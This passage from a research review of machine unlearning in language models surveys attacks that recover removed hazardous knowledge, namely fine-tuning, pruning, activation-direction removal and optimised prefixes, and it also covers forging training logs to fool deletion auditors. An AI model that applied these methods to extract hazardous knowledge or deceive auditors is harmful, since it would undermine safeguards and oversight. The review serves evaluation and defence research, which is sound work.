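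Their experiments give mixed support for the assumptions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, gradient difference reduced accuracy on multiple-choice image questions from 74.9% to 4.3% for the subjects to be forgotten and from 72.3% to 48.5% for those to be kept. The drop for the subjects to be kept looks like the predicted loss. But on fill-in-the-blank image questions about those same subjects, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 54.6%. Part of the rise may come from practice with the format, since the method trains on retain data, but the original model was evidently not close to its best on this task.

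The contrast with fine-tuned knowledge also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If the same three assumptions held around the fine-tuned model, removing fine-tuned knowledge would also increase the loss relative to that model. In practice, a developer usually has a copy of the weights from just before fine-tuning, but there is no comparable copy for hazardous facts scattered throughout pretraining. Any checkpoint from before the model was trained on those facts would also lack most of its other knowledge.

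### Why weights cannot show which data a model saw

An earlier paper, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), examines proof of deletion. The adversary is a company that claims to have deleted someone's data but has not changed its model. The company shows an auditor a training log that lists the weights at each step and the examples used to update them. The auditor repeats the updates and checks that they lead to the recorded weights.

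Training usually averages the gradients of a small group of examples, called a minibatch. To fake a deletion, the company looks for another minibatch that leaves out the person's data but has nearly the same average gradient, and puts it in the log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Large minibatches make it easier because averages vary less. If the gradients of single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, the average $\bar g$ over $b$ independent examples satisfies

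$$\Pr\big(\lVert \bar g-\mathbb{E}\,\bar g\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Two large minibatches are therefore likely to produce almost the same update. The auditor has to accept small differences anyway, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

The theorem assumes the company can choose the minibatch size and draw as many new examples as it likes. Under those assumptions, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset can be extended to a larger one whose training log the company could forge using entirely different examples. In a small test with LeNet5, an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, forged updates with minibatches of 1,000 differed from the real ones by about $10^{-6}$. The difference stayed below $10^{-4}$ when the replacements came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

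Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company cannot prove it has unlearned something by showing its final weights or its training log. If unlearning only means having weights that training without the data could have produced, the company may be able to satisfy the definition by doing nothing. They argue that auditors need to check the unlearning procedure.

Later work suggests that forging may be easier to detect than this implies. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the set of possible data points whose gradient matches a given one to within $\varepsilon$ is very small. In linear regression, its volume shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under broader conditions, it shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model's gradients. If $d-r$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$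 is 0.01, that factor is $10^{-20}$. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests. Dixit and colleagues also cite work by Suliman and colleagues, in which forged minibatches usually produced larger errors than the normal randomness of training does.

The forged minibatches in the digit experiment consisted of ordinary training images, so a test for unusual data might not have caught them. The two results probably differ because the small-volume bound matters most when the tolerance is very tight, while forging with ordinary data needs a somewhat looser tolerance. Cryptography might allow auditors to check the procedure directly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a computation without seeing the private data. The system includes defences against two known forging attacks.

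Which documents a model learned from matters much less when the knowledge is hazardous. A successful extraction attack can prove that the model has the knowledge, even though no one can prove from the weights where it came from.

### Knowledge that a model can infer or a user can supply

The most general argument against unlearning is informal, not a theorem. If a model knows A and B, and together they imply C, it may be able to infer C even after a developer has removed C. One critic of unlearning sees three options for the developer: remove A or B as well, weaken the model's reasoning, or train it not to draw this one conclusion. Removing A or B loses useful knowledge, and weakening the model's reasoning damages it everywhere. The critic expects training in such a narrow exception to be fragile because neural networks tend to learn simple rules. That is plausible but unproven, and the recovery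 experiments are consistent with it.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make a related argument about prompts. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger but leaves "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about it. They call this "ununlearning" and argue that it works even on a model retrained from scratch on data that doesn't mention tigers.

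The two arguments require different things of an attacker. If the model can infer C by itself, the attacker only has to ask. Otherwise, the attacker has to find the missing knowledge and put it in a prompt, and the model then helps by explaining or applying it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a real example of the second case, since they could use hazardous information from a prompt.

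These arguments apply best to concepts, general methods and conclusions that follow from common knowledge. Many of these have both good and bad uses. A model that writes secure code has to understand how software fails, and the same understanding helps an attacker. As models get better at reasoning, they can also reach conclusions further from their training data.

By contrast, a model can't work out an arbitrary fact $C$ by reasoning from everything it keeps, $R$, if the two are unrelated, because then $I(C;R)=0$. Examples include the random birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiments, passwords, and the titles of invented books. A user who can type the missing birthday into a prompt already knows it. The critic accepts that unlearning might work for private data and rare facts, and Shumailov and colleagues leave the privacy use out of their argument.

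Some hazardous knowledge consists of general principles that a capable model might work out from textbook biology, but it also includes measurements that appear in only one or two papers, which the model could not deduce. How much protection removal gives therefore depends on whether attackers mainly lack particular facts or the skill to use them. Retraining from scratch has the same limitation, so it is a limit on what removing knowledge can achieve and not evidence that unlearning methods leave knowledge behind. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies, but expect filters to have limits too.

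### Missing the reference and keeping the knowledge

The example with two weights also shows that failing to match the retrained reference is different from leaving information recoverable. If the label in dataset A is an unknown number $y$ instead of 1, training on B and then A, followed by seven steps of gradient ascent, gives weights of approximately $(0.026y,\,0)$. For moderate values of $y$, the predictions are close to the reference's, but anyone who knows the training procedure can recover $y$ by dividing the first weight by 0.026.

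Adding 5 to both weights of the reference, $(0,0)$, gives a model that makes badly wrong predictions and fails the test of retrain equivalence. Yet this model contains no information about $y$, because neither the reference nor the added 5 depends on $y$.

Both situations can arise in real models. The model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to match an oracle is an example of the first. As for the second, the results of Yu and colleagues suggest that a model retrained entirely without the forget set, and which therefore learned nothing from it, could still fail to match the reference if the remaining training stages were in a different order.

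A theorem about hazardous knowledge would have to show that, for every edit within a given limit on computation and lost ability, some attack recovers the knowledge with much less effort than it takes to teach it to a model that never had it. The proof by Chew and colleagues comes closest on lost ability, since it gives a minimum for the loss. But its definition of successful forgetting requires only a low target score, and the RMU version of Zephyr-7B had a low score while it still held most of the answers.

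## Which attackers and budgets the experiments covered

Li and colleagues developed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send prompts and receive replies. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees the model's output and the scores behind each predicted token, but not its internal activations. This attacker may also misuse a fine-tuning service, in which the company trains the model on a customer's data. They respond that the company can unlearn after that training, immediately before it makes the model available. In a later version of their paper, they write that fine-tuning after unlearning "is not covered by our threat model".

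RMU's developers used CUT, the forerunner of RMU, to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B. They then fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity text until the loss stopped falling, and its WMDP score recovered. (The first version of their paper calls this text the retain set in one place and the forget set in another.) They concluded that the method does not protect models with published weights, and they listed as a limitation that attackers could "trivially" put the knowledge back. The relearning attacks of 2024 therefore confirmed a weakness that RMU's developers had already reported.

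However, the same paper also makes the stronger claim that a primary motivation for unlearning is that nobody should be able to recover the knowledge, even with an optimised attack. In the first version, Li and colleagues took the failure of probes as a sign that the method did more than hide information. To test optimised prompts, they ran GCG on Yi-34B with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. Two questions and one type of search are weak evidence that the knowledge could not be recovered.

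Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker, who can change the weights and activations and has the original model, has more access than RMU assumes. They give two reasons for testing this attacker. Such access lets them check whether unlearning removed knowledge from the weights, and resistance to such attackers matters more as open models become more powerful. The first reason is sound regardless of RMU's purpose, because a test of what the weights contain should use the weights. The second concerns open models, which Li and colleagues had said their method would not protect against relearning.

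### What the experiments tested

The table summarises the main attack experiments from the earlier sections. Model sizes are in billions of weights. The last column gives the control that never had the knowledge. If an experiment had no such control, the column gives any other safeguard against teaching the model the answers.

| Study | Largest model | Unlearning method | Attacker access | Data supplied | Budget | Measure | Never-taught control or substitute |
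|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues | 7 | Eldan and Russinovich's | Weights | Harry Potter novels | 800 or 8,000 sentences | Graded completions, trivia | None |
| Hu and colleagues, WMDP | 8 | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU | Weights or fine-tuning service | General text on related topics | Paragraphs on the topics of 15 questions | Graded replies, multiple choice | Text meant to omit the answers |
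| Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning | 7 | RMU, NPO | Weights | Forget-set or general biology material | 5 to 1,000 examples | Multiple choice | General biology material |
| Łucki and colleagues, prefix | 7 | RMU, NPO | Weights and original model | Test questions | 6 questions and a search | Multiple choice | None |
| Deeb and Roger | 8 | RMU, gradient difference, wrong answers | Weights | Other removed facts | 628 facts | Multiple choice | Yes, for the invented birthdays |
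| Xu and colleagues | 8 | Gradient ascent, NPO, WAGLE and others | Weights | Forget-set, retain-set or unrelated text | 10% to 100% of the forget set's size | Accuracy on the forget set | Unrelated text |
| Doshi and Stickland, prompts | 8 | RMU, LLMU | Prompts | Examples from other subjects, rewording, translation | One prompt per question | Multiple choice | Prompts without the answers |
| Pan and Wang | 8 | Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU | Prompts and answer probabilities | Follow-ups or earlier exchanges | Up to five earlier exchanges | Multiple choice | None |
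| *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* | 14 | Twelve methods | Weights | Forget set or unrelated tasks | Short fine-tuning | Multiple choice, written replies | Unrelated tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | Three methods, then distillation | Weights | The removed material | Varied | Speed of relearning | Yes, in the small models |

The largest unlearned model fine-tuned in these experiments had 14 billion weights. Li and colleagues unlearned a 34-billion-weight model but do not report a relearning attack on it. A larger model may store each fact in more places, which would make removal harder, but its extra capacity may also make it easier to change one subject without damaging others. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

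There is also little evidence about skills. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from their test, and Lee and colleagues studied Korean and arithmetic only in small models. Chemistry hardly appears because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it, as they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

The most important gap for safety is that none of these experiments gave a recovered model a long, open-ended task or measured whether a person got further with its help. Li and colleagues note that their questions don't test whether a model would give useful, timely help to someone planning an attack, and they warn that a low score could create a false sense of safety.

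### If users can only send prompts

The experiments with ordinary prompts and scripted conversations apply directly here. Several of them scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. This is fair for the attacker Li and colleagues describe, who receives those probabilities, but it assumes more access than someone using a chat window has. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and similar tests also use fixed prompts, whereas a person can change tactics. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) had human testers try to get biology knowledge out of a version of Llama-3-8B unlearned with RMU.

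An attacker can use an optimised prefix against a private model only if a prefix found on a similar open model also works on it, and the search is unreliable even when run on the target model itself. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), an RMU model's accuracy stayed near chance with the kind of prefix that Łucki and colleagues used, although removing directions from the model's activations restored most of the lost accuracy.

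Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot fine-tune it, prune it or change its activations. Alone, these attacks show that information remains in the model, but they don't show that a prompt could retrieve it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that these attacks can also help predict what prompts might achieve.

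Prompt testing can miss the most effective prompts. If $a_{\text{found}}$ is the highest score that testers reach with prompts and $a_{\text{max}}$ is the highest that any prompt could reach, then $a_{\text{found}} \le a_{\text{max}}$, and nobody knows how large the difference is. Che and colleagues propose attacking the weights and activations, much as engineers test a building under heavier loads than it will carry. If these attacks usually do better than prompts, their score gives a cautious estimate of $a_{\text{max}}$.

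One study applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each training run. A public TAR model brought the total to 65. The study attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, pruning and perturbing the activations. Each attack had to work for any question, so it could not just force the right answer to a particular one.

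The table gives the best version of each method. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10. Two methods are new here. RR (representation rerouting) redirects activations on unwanted content, and PB&J is short for PullBack & proJect.

| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
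| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Tampering attacks worked better than prompt attacks on all eight unlearned models. Across the whole set, models more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so the attacks were partly measuring the same weaknesses.

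The tampering score is a very loose forecast of prompt attacks, though. For RR it is 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. It doesn't rank the methods well either. Across the eight models in the table, the correlation between the accuracy gains from tampering and from prompts is only about 0.4, and it depends on ELM and TAR. Among the other six, the two RMU models gained the least from tampering and the most from prompts. Che and colleagues calculated their correlations from all the saved versions. Some of these had probably unlearned very little, so neither type of attack had much to restore, which alone would produce some correlation.

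Tampering is not guaranteed to outperform prompting. On the original Llama, the best prompt did better than the best tampering attack. The experiments also use five kinds of prompt to represent every attack that people may invent later, and Łucki and colleagues showed how much adapting a search to a particular method can improve it. A low score after strong tampering would be reassuring about prompts if the model still worked properly, but the only low score in the table is for TAR, whose model could barely hold a conversation.

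Che and colleagues also rate the methods before any attack. If $W$ is accuracy on WMDP biology and $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, the score for an unlearned model $M'$ made from $M$ is

$$S = \frac{[W(M)-W(M')] - [U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-0.25}.$$

An $S$ score of 1 means chance-level accuracy on biology with no loss elsewhere. ELM scored 0.95, the second highest, yet tampering restored all its lost accuracy. $S$ measures how an unlearned model behaves in ordinary use, but not how well it resists attacks.

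### If the developer runs a fine-tuning service

The relearning experiments apply almost directly to a service that unlearns once and then lets customers fine-tune the result. The main difference is that the company can inspect the customers' training data. Inspection would catch papers from the forget set, but probably not general biology or the school maths problems that restored an RMU model in the 2026 replication. The company can also limit how often a customer tries again. Attacks that prune the model or remove directions do not apply, because customers can't access the weights or activations.

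Li and colleagues proposed unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning instead of before it. All the experiments in the table applied unlearning first, so none of them tested this order. Other results give conflicting hints about whether it would work. Deeb and Roger found signs that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. But when Yu, He and colleagues varied the training order, models were usually slowest to forget what they had learned last, which here would be a malicious customer's data.

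Under this arrangement, the company also has to apply unlearning to each customised model separately and check the result, since the same settings may work differently after different training. Unlearning may also harm honest customers. A vaccine laboratory that fine-tunes a model on virology, for example, could lose much of the benefit it paid for when the company applies RMU.

A fairly simple experiment could test Li and colleagues' proposal. One team would fine-tune a model on data designed to survive unlearning, and another would then apply the company's standard unlearning procedure without seeing that data. Testers would use only prompts to check whether the hazardous knowledge was still available.

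### If the developer publishes the weights

Anyone who has downloaded the model can run every attack in the earlier sections. They can try many settings, keep the best result and ignore any rules about use. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods, even RepNoise, within 16 steps.

Some of the experiments still assume that the attacker has the original model. But unlearning protects a published model only if the developer has never released the original, since otherwise people can download that instead. Łucki and colleagues use two ways of removing directions from the activations, and only the one that works without the original applies here. They also suggest that an attacker could make a substitute for the original by fine-tuning the unlearned model. That works as a research tool, but an attacker with a good substitute already has the knowledge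 the attack is meant to recover.

A successful attack also spreads more easily here, because one skilled person can recover the knowledge and publish the new weights for everyone else to download. The protection therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result.

### What "ten examples" leaves out

Łucki and colleagues used ten training examples in one attack, but they also relied on a public benchmark for checking whether it had worked, a retain set that RMU's developers had already collected, and the expertise to choose suitable training settings. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the format of the data may also matter. A person without this knowledge might fine-tune on ten unsuitable examples, see no change and give up.

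Six questions may seem a smaller budget than ten examples, but the prefix attack's search also used the original model and an understanding of how RMU disturbs activations. The failed searches by Li and colleagues and in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* show that computing time does not make up for a poorly suited search. Che and colleagues found that tampering required fewer runs of the model than the leading prompt attacks.

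Finding an attack and using it are separate costs. If finding it costs $F$, each use costs $c$, and $n$ people share the work, then the average cost per person is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

For a published model, $n$ can be large and $c$ may be little more than a download. If the model is private and offered through a fine-tuning service, each attacker has to repeat the training under an account that the company can close. The company can also change its unlearning method, and attackers then have to spend much of $F$ again. Needing ten examples could therefore be a minor obstacle to attacking a published model but a considerable one to attacking a private model.

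Measuring how much protection comes from unlearning requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, as well as a count of the attack's full budget. A single sentence can teach a model one invented birthday, so recovering that birthday from one sentence would not be evidence against an unlearning method. Learning a whole field takes much more text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related material. Even if each of Łucki and colleagues' ten examples had been a long paper of 10,000 tokens, they would have totaled 100,000 tokens, one three-thousandth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*.

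The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is far too large to be explained by unreported effort such as finding good training settings. Someone who can find those settings for ten papers can also find them for ten thousand. By this standard, RMU barely reduced the skill that an attacker with the weights needed, and it preserved almost all of the reduction in required data that the original training had provided.

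### Unlearning in agents

All the deployments above assume that the model answers from its own weights. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which search documents, query databases and act on the results. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, tested unlearning in this setting. (They are not the group that proved the theorem about training order.)

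The experiment used 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. The agents were supposed to forget 1,000 of them, and the test questions covered 800 of these as well as people whose details the agents should keep. Each run put the details in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of passages or a database. A question counted as a leak if the detail appeared anywhere in what the agent produced, including its written reasoning, its requests to tools, the results that came back and a summary requested afterwards.

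In one example, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the agent's answer, but the date remained in the result the database had returned. When the details were in the prompt, the passages or the database, a Llama-3.1-8B agent with no unlearning revealed them in 22% to 86% of cases. TOFU and another standard benchmark, MUSE, detected no leak, because they test only what is in the weights.

The details in those runs had never been in the weights, so no change to the weights could have removed them, and that range does not measure a failure to unlearn. The runs show that a company can't meet a deletion request by editing the model if the person's record is still in its database. How serious the leak is also depends on what users can see, but hiding the tool results would not have been enough, because with the database, the agent's final answer alone contained the detail in 83% of cases.

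The runs with details in the weights are a better test of unlearning. None of twenty published methods demonstrably removed those details. After some methods, a direct question could still retrieve them. Some methods broke the agent, and others produced a model that did not match a retrained reference. A method based on refusal training resisted the questions, but there was no proof that it had removed the details. The best method also differed between models.

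Only ECO made the agent forget selectively, by detecting questions about the chosen people and scrambling their names before they reached the model. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses the details without removing them. Łucki and colleagues had left ECO out of their study for this reason. Such a filter might still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, if attackers cannot find wording it misses.

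K-Bench also shows how damage can look like forgetting. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues gave the agent additional weights that they had trained only on other people's details. The agent stopped following its instructions in 92.8% of cases and leaked nothing, even though the details it could have leaked were still in its prompt, passages or database. The benchmark's main score therefore falls when a method breaks the agent or affects people the agent should remember.

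These results cover personal facts that models with at most 9 billion weights learned through fine-tuning, not hazardous knowledge from pretraining. The questions were fixed in advance, so a persistent attacker might extract more. Yu and colleagues say their tests do not refute what the methods' developers reported on other benchmarks.

Tools can reintroduce hazardous knowledge, just as a user's prompt can. An agent with a search engine may find a paper that its developer removed from the training data, so the developer would also have to control what the agent can look up.

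## How papers, forum posts and policy reports restate the results

Most readers learn about these experiments from a sentence or two in someone else's work. In a 2009 study in the *BMJ*, Steven Greenberg traced how researchers cited a claim about a protein in a muscle disease. He found that repeated citation had turned a hypothesis into accepted fact, while most papers ignored the contrary findings. Comparing restatements with their sources can show whether something similar has happened to the results on unlearning attacks.

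An attack result holds for a particular unlearning method, model, attacker access, attack budget and measure. A single sentence can state all five: fine-tuning the weights of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten general biology texts restored most of its lost multiple-choice accuracy. Omitting any of them broadens the claim, and readers usually can't tell that a condition is missing.

### Where the compression starts

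Some of the shortening happens in the original papers. In their abstract, Łucki and colleagues say that ten unrelated examples recover "most hazardous capabilities" in models edited with RMU. In their introduction, they leave out RMU and say that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples can "completely undo unlearning". In their discussion, they say that the attacks recovered "the entire unlearned information".

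The share of lost accuracy that an attack restores is

$$s = \frac{a_{\text{attack}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where each $a$ is a score on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives this share, calculated from their scores.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 forget-set examples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| 10 retain-set examples | 92% | 66% | 80% |
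| Removing directions from the activations | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Optimised prefix | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Pruning | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Reading intermediate layers | 6% | 26% | 56% |

It is accurate to say that fine-tuning on ten examples recovers "most" of the unlearned knowledge. "Completely" is accurate for RMU when the attacker removes directions, and for all three models after fine-tuning on a thousand retain-set examples, a hundred times the number people usually quote. The word "unrelated" needs care because the ten examples came from biology.

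In their discussion, Łucki and colleagues head one paragraph "Existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training". Two paragraphs later, they write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" and is consistently more robust than the other two models. In the table, NPO regained less than the refusal-trained model under all six attacks and had a slightly higher MMLU score, while RMU regained more than the refusal-trained model under five of the six. The heading is fair if it means that the same kinds of attack work on all three models, as the text beneath it argues, but wrong, at least in biology, if it is read to mean that they work equally well.

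"Consistently" is slightly too strong in the other direction, because RMU resisted the reading of intermediate layers better than NPO did.

The same paper describes earlier tests of RMU inconsistently. In the related work, Łucki and colleagues call the tests that RMU had survived, GCG and probing, white-box attacks. In the discussion, they call the tests in the original RMU evaluation black-box, and contrast their failure with the success of their own white-box attacks. The first description is correct, because GCG uses the model's gradients and probing reads its activations, so Li and colleagues had also used the model's internals. The design of the attacks changed too, as the adapted version of GCG shows, so the inadequacy of black-box tests is only part of the explanation.

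Doshi and Stickland's prompts are also described in two different ways. The related work section says they recovered "moderate amounts" of knowledge, while the discussion says they "failed to elicit" it. Each description fits part of the data, since the prompts recovered a good deal from LLMU and very little from RMU, but neither specifies the unlearning method.

### Small errors in a critical paper

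Feng and colleagues are among the strictest critics of these evaluations, but even they misstate a result. They report that relearning on five retain-set samples raised the RMU model's accuracy to 62.4%. Łucki and colleagues got 62.4% from five forget-set examples, and 61.6% from ten retain-set examples.

The difference matters because Feng and colleagues cite the figure to explain why they study relearning on the retain set, which gives stronger evidence that knowledge survived. The slip halves the amount of data and moves it to the set less likely to teach the answers. Their argument would have been almost as strong with the correct figure, which is only 0.8 points lower, but anyone who copies the sentence will attach the higher score to the wrong data.

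Feng and colleagues also write that Hu and colleagues retrained a model on a small, "unrelated" dataset, but in the WMDP experiment the retraining text was about the topics of the test questions.

They also first report that Che and colleagues suggest fine-tuning attacks "tend to" give an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. A page later, they drop the qualifier and write that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound". The bound did not hold for the original Llama model, where a prompt attack did best.

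All three changes make the attacks look stronger than they were. The paper's purpose is to question these attacks, so the changes probably came from haste rather than a wish to win the argument. Anyone who summarises this work in haste could make similar errors.

In a fourth case, Feng and colleagues say that existing evaluations largely conclude that unlearning is ineffective, citing only the WMDP paper. They may cite it only because it supplied the benchmark, but the paper mostly argues that unlearning is effective.

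### A survey that calls the evidence unambiguous

People who don't read the experiments often rely on surveys, so surveys matter more than single citations. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) review unlearning as a security measure in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They call the evidence from Łucki and colleagues on white-box attackers "unambiguous" and support this with three statements.

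Removing directions from the activations raised accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, about the same as the original 64.4%. This happened only with RMU, an unlearning method the passage does not name, and only when the attacker also had the original model.

The second statement is that 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights account for the entire unlearning effect. The 2.4% figure comes from the refusal-trained model, which Łucki and colleagues included as a baseline. The word "entire" is also wrong, because pruning those weights restored only part of the lost accuracy.

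In the third statement, Shankar and colleagues repeat the comparison with safety training but leave out the finding about NPO that qualifies it, so a reader of the survey would not know that one of the two unlearning methods did noticeably better than the other.

The survey is more careful than most about attacker access, however. Shankar and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send prompts, attackers who also know the model's design and how it was unlearned, and attackers who have the weights. They argue that the defence a company needs depends on the threat. They say suppressing output may be enough to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted text, but not to keep hazardous knowledge from attackers.

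Shankar and colleagues conclude overall that no family of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, by which they mean matching the retrained reference. Nobody has that reference for WMDP, and they acknowledge that current benchmarks can confirm failure but cannot certify success. The survey's evidence supports a mixture of two different findings, that no method has achieved true forgetting and that no test could show that a method had achieved it.

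Shankar and colleagues list thirteen gradient-based methods in a table and class twelve of them as behavioural suppression. Seven of the thirteen date from 2025 or 2026, after Łucki and colleagues' experiments. Shankar and colleagues' main reason for the classification is that the methods train on the model's outputs and so offer no guarantee about its internal representations. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a method without a guarantee may still remove a lot of information, and finding out would require attacking each one.

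The remaining method, Forgetting-MarI, limits the influence the forget set can still have beyond what the retain set already supports. Shankar and colleagues also write that applying differential privacy during the original training can provide formal guarantees about deletion. These guarantees don't help with a model trained without differential privacy, but because the survey includes them, its contents are more varied than its headline.

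### What introductions and reference lists leave out

In the introduction to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao and colleagues write that state-of-the-art unlearning methods have recovery rates above 88%, citing Deeb and Roger. That figure covers only knowledge from pretraining, not the invented birthdays. Xiao and colleagues also say that anyone can undo the unlearning of an open model through "minimal fine-tuning", though Deeb and Roger's attacker retrained on 628 facts.

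Researchers who propose a new method have a reason to use their introduction to describe older methods as broken. Yet in the same paper's tests, MLP Breaking with CIR, which combines existing techniques, prevented more than half of the accuracy lost on the cybersecurity questions from returning. "Current methods fail" was therefore too broad even for the methods in that paper.

Detail is also lost when a writer groups many studies under one phrase. Sangyeon Yoon, Yeachan Jun and Albert No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, say that "simple input-level variations", such as rewording, translation and jailbreak prompts, often recover forgotten content. They cite four papers for this, including the one by Łucki and colleagues. The optimised prefix in that paper is an input, but it was not simple to find, because the search had to be adapted to RMU and required the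 weights and the original model. A company that relied on Yoon, Jun and No's sentence would overestimate what its users can do by typing.

The table shows which conditions survive in five of these restatements.

| Restatement | Method | Model | Access | Budget | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 62.4% | Kept | Missing | Kept | Wrong | Kept |
| Shankar and colleagues, 64.7% | Missing | Missing | Partly kept | Missing | Kept |
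| Shankar and colleagues, ten examples | Kept | Missing | Kept | Kept | Vague |
| Xiao and colleagues, 88% | Missing | Missing | Kept | Missing | Partly kept |
| Yoon and colleagues, input variations | Missing | Missing | Misleading | Missing | Missing |

None of the five passages names the model, although Feng and colleagues name it later. The omission matters because these experiments used only small models.

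Łucki and colleagues restate Deeb and Roger's result better, in one sentence that keeps the methods, the type of access and the most important feature of the data. They say that RMU and two other methods are not robust to fine-tuning on data from the unlearned distribution, even when that data is not directly related to the rest of the knowledge. In the next sentence, they say more loosely that the result supports their finding that "current LLM unlearning techniques" obfuscate knowledge.

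Forum posts can be as exact as papers. In July 2024, two months before Łucki and colleagues posted their paper, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai published a LessWrong post titled "Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow". Łucki and colleagues report that removing a single direction across all layers raised the model's accuracy to 54.2%. That recovers about 70% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, so the word "mostly" fits. The title also names the unlearning method, which many later summaries leave out.

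### Roger's post and a result that changed

Fabien Roger announced his paper with Deeb in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. He writes there that, "on all datasets", no technique comes close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

This no longer matches the paper's results for the birthdays. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy after retraining was well under half of the original model's. Roger wrote the post before he and Deeb corrected the birthday data, and the sentence has not changed since.

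Someone who reads the post correctly and cites it today can still misreport the paper. The correction matters because it is the paper's main evidence that some unlearning methods can remove some knowledge.

"Halving" is also a harder target than it sounds, because guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-option test. A method that removed half of what a model knew would lower a score of 60% only to 42.5%. For pretrained facts, the recovery rate of at least 88% still supports Roger's conclusion.

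Roger adds that current techniques are much closer to refusal training than to removing information. This is his interpretation, because the experiments did not include a refusal-trained model, though Łucki and colleagues did test one.

Roger doesn't think removing information from the weights is impossible, and he gives three reasons for hope. First, a developer could train the model on documents containing false facts, so that it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. The simplest version of this, training on wrong answers, failed in the paper, and Roger warns that a fuller version could mislead users or let someone catalogue the planted errors. Second, researchers might learn enough about how training stores a fact to reverse the process, though he has no specific proposal. Finally, developers could filter the training data so that the model never learns the information.

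His reservations resemble those of Shumailov and colleagues. Removing information from a model cannot stop it from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, rediscovering the removed information or learning it again from a prompt.

A reader objected that the test could mistake a successful removal for a failed one. Suppose someone precisely removed everything about Harry Potter from a model. This might leave a hole in the shape of the missing knowledge, and a little fine-tuning on related text could then restore the knowledge, making it look as if it had never gone. The reply was that a hole offers little protection if an attacker can rebuild the knowledge from it, since a misaligned model might be able to infer the knowledge from the hole too. Under Deeb and Roger's definition the reply is right, because if the shape of the hole reveals the facts, the weights still contain information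 about them.

Another comment, apparently Roger's own, describes good robustness to fine-tuning as "hopeless" against an attacker with full access and decent resources. This refers to stopping the attacker from training a model to do a chosen task, though out of context it could easily be read as saying that unlearning is hopeless. According to the same comment, the difficulty of preventing such training helps with measuring unlearning, because a fine-tuning attack can then reveal whatever knowledge remains in the model.

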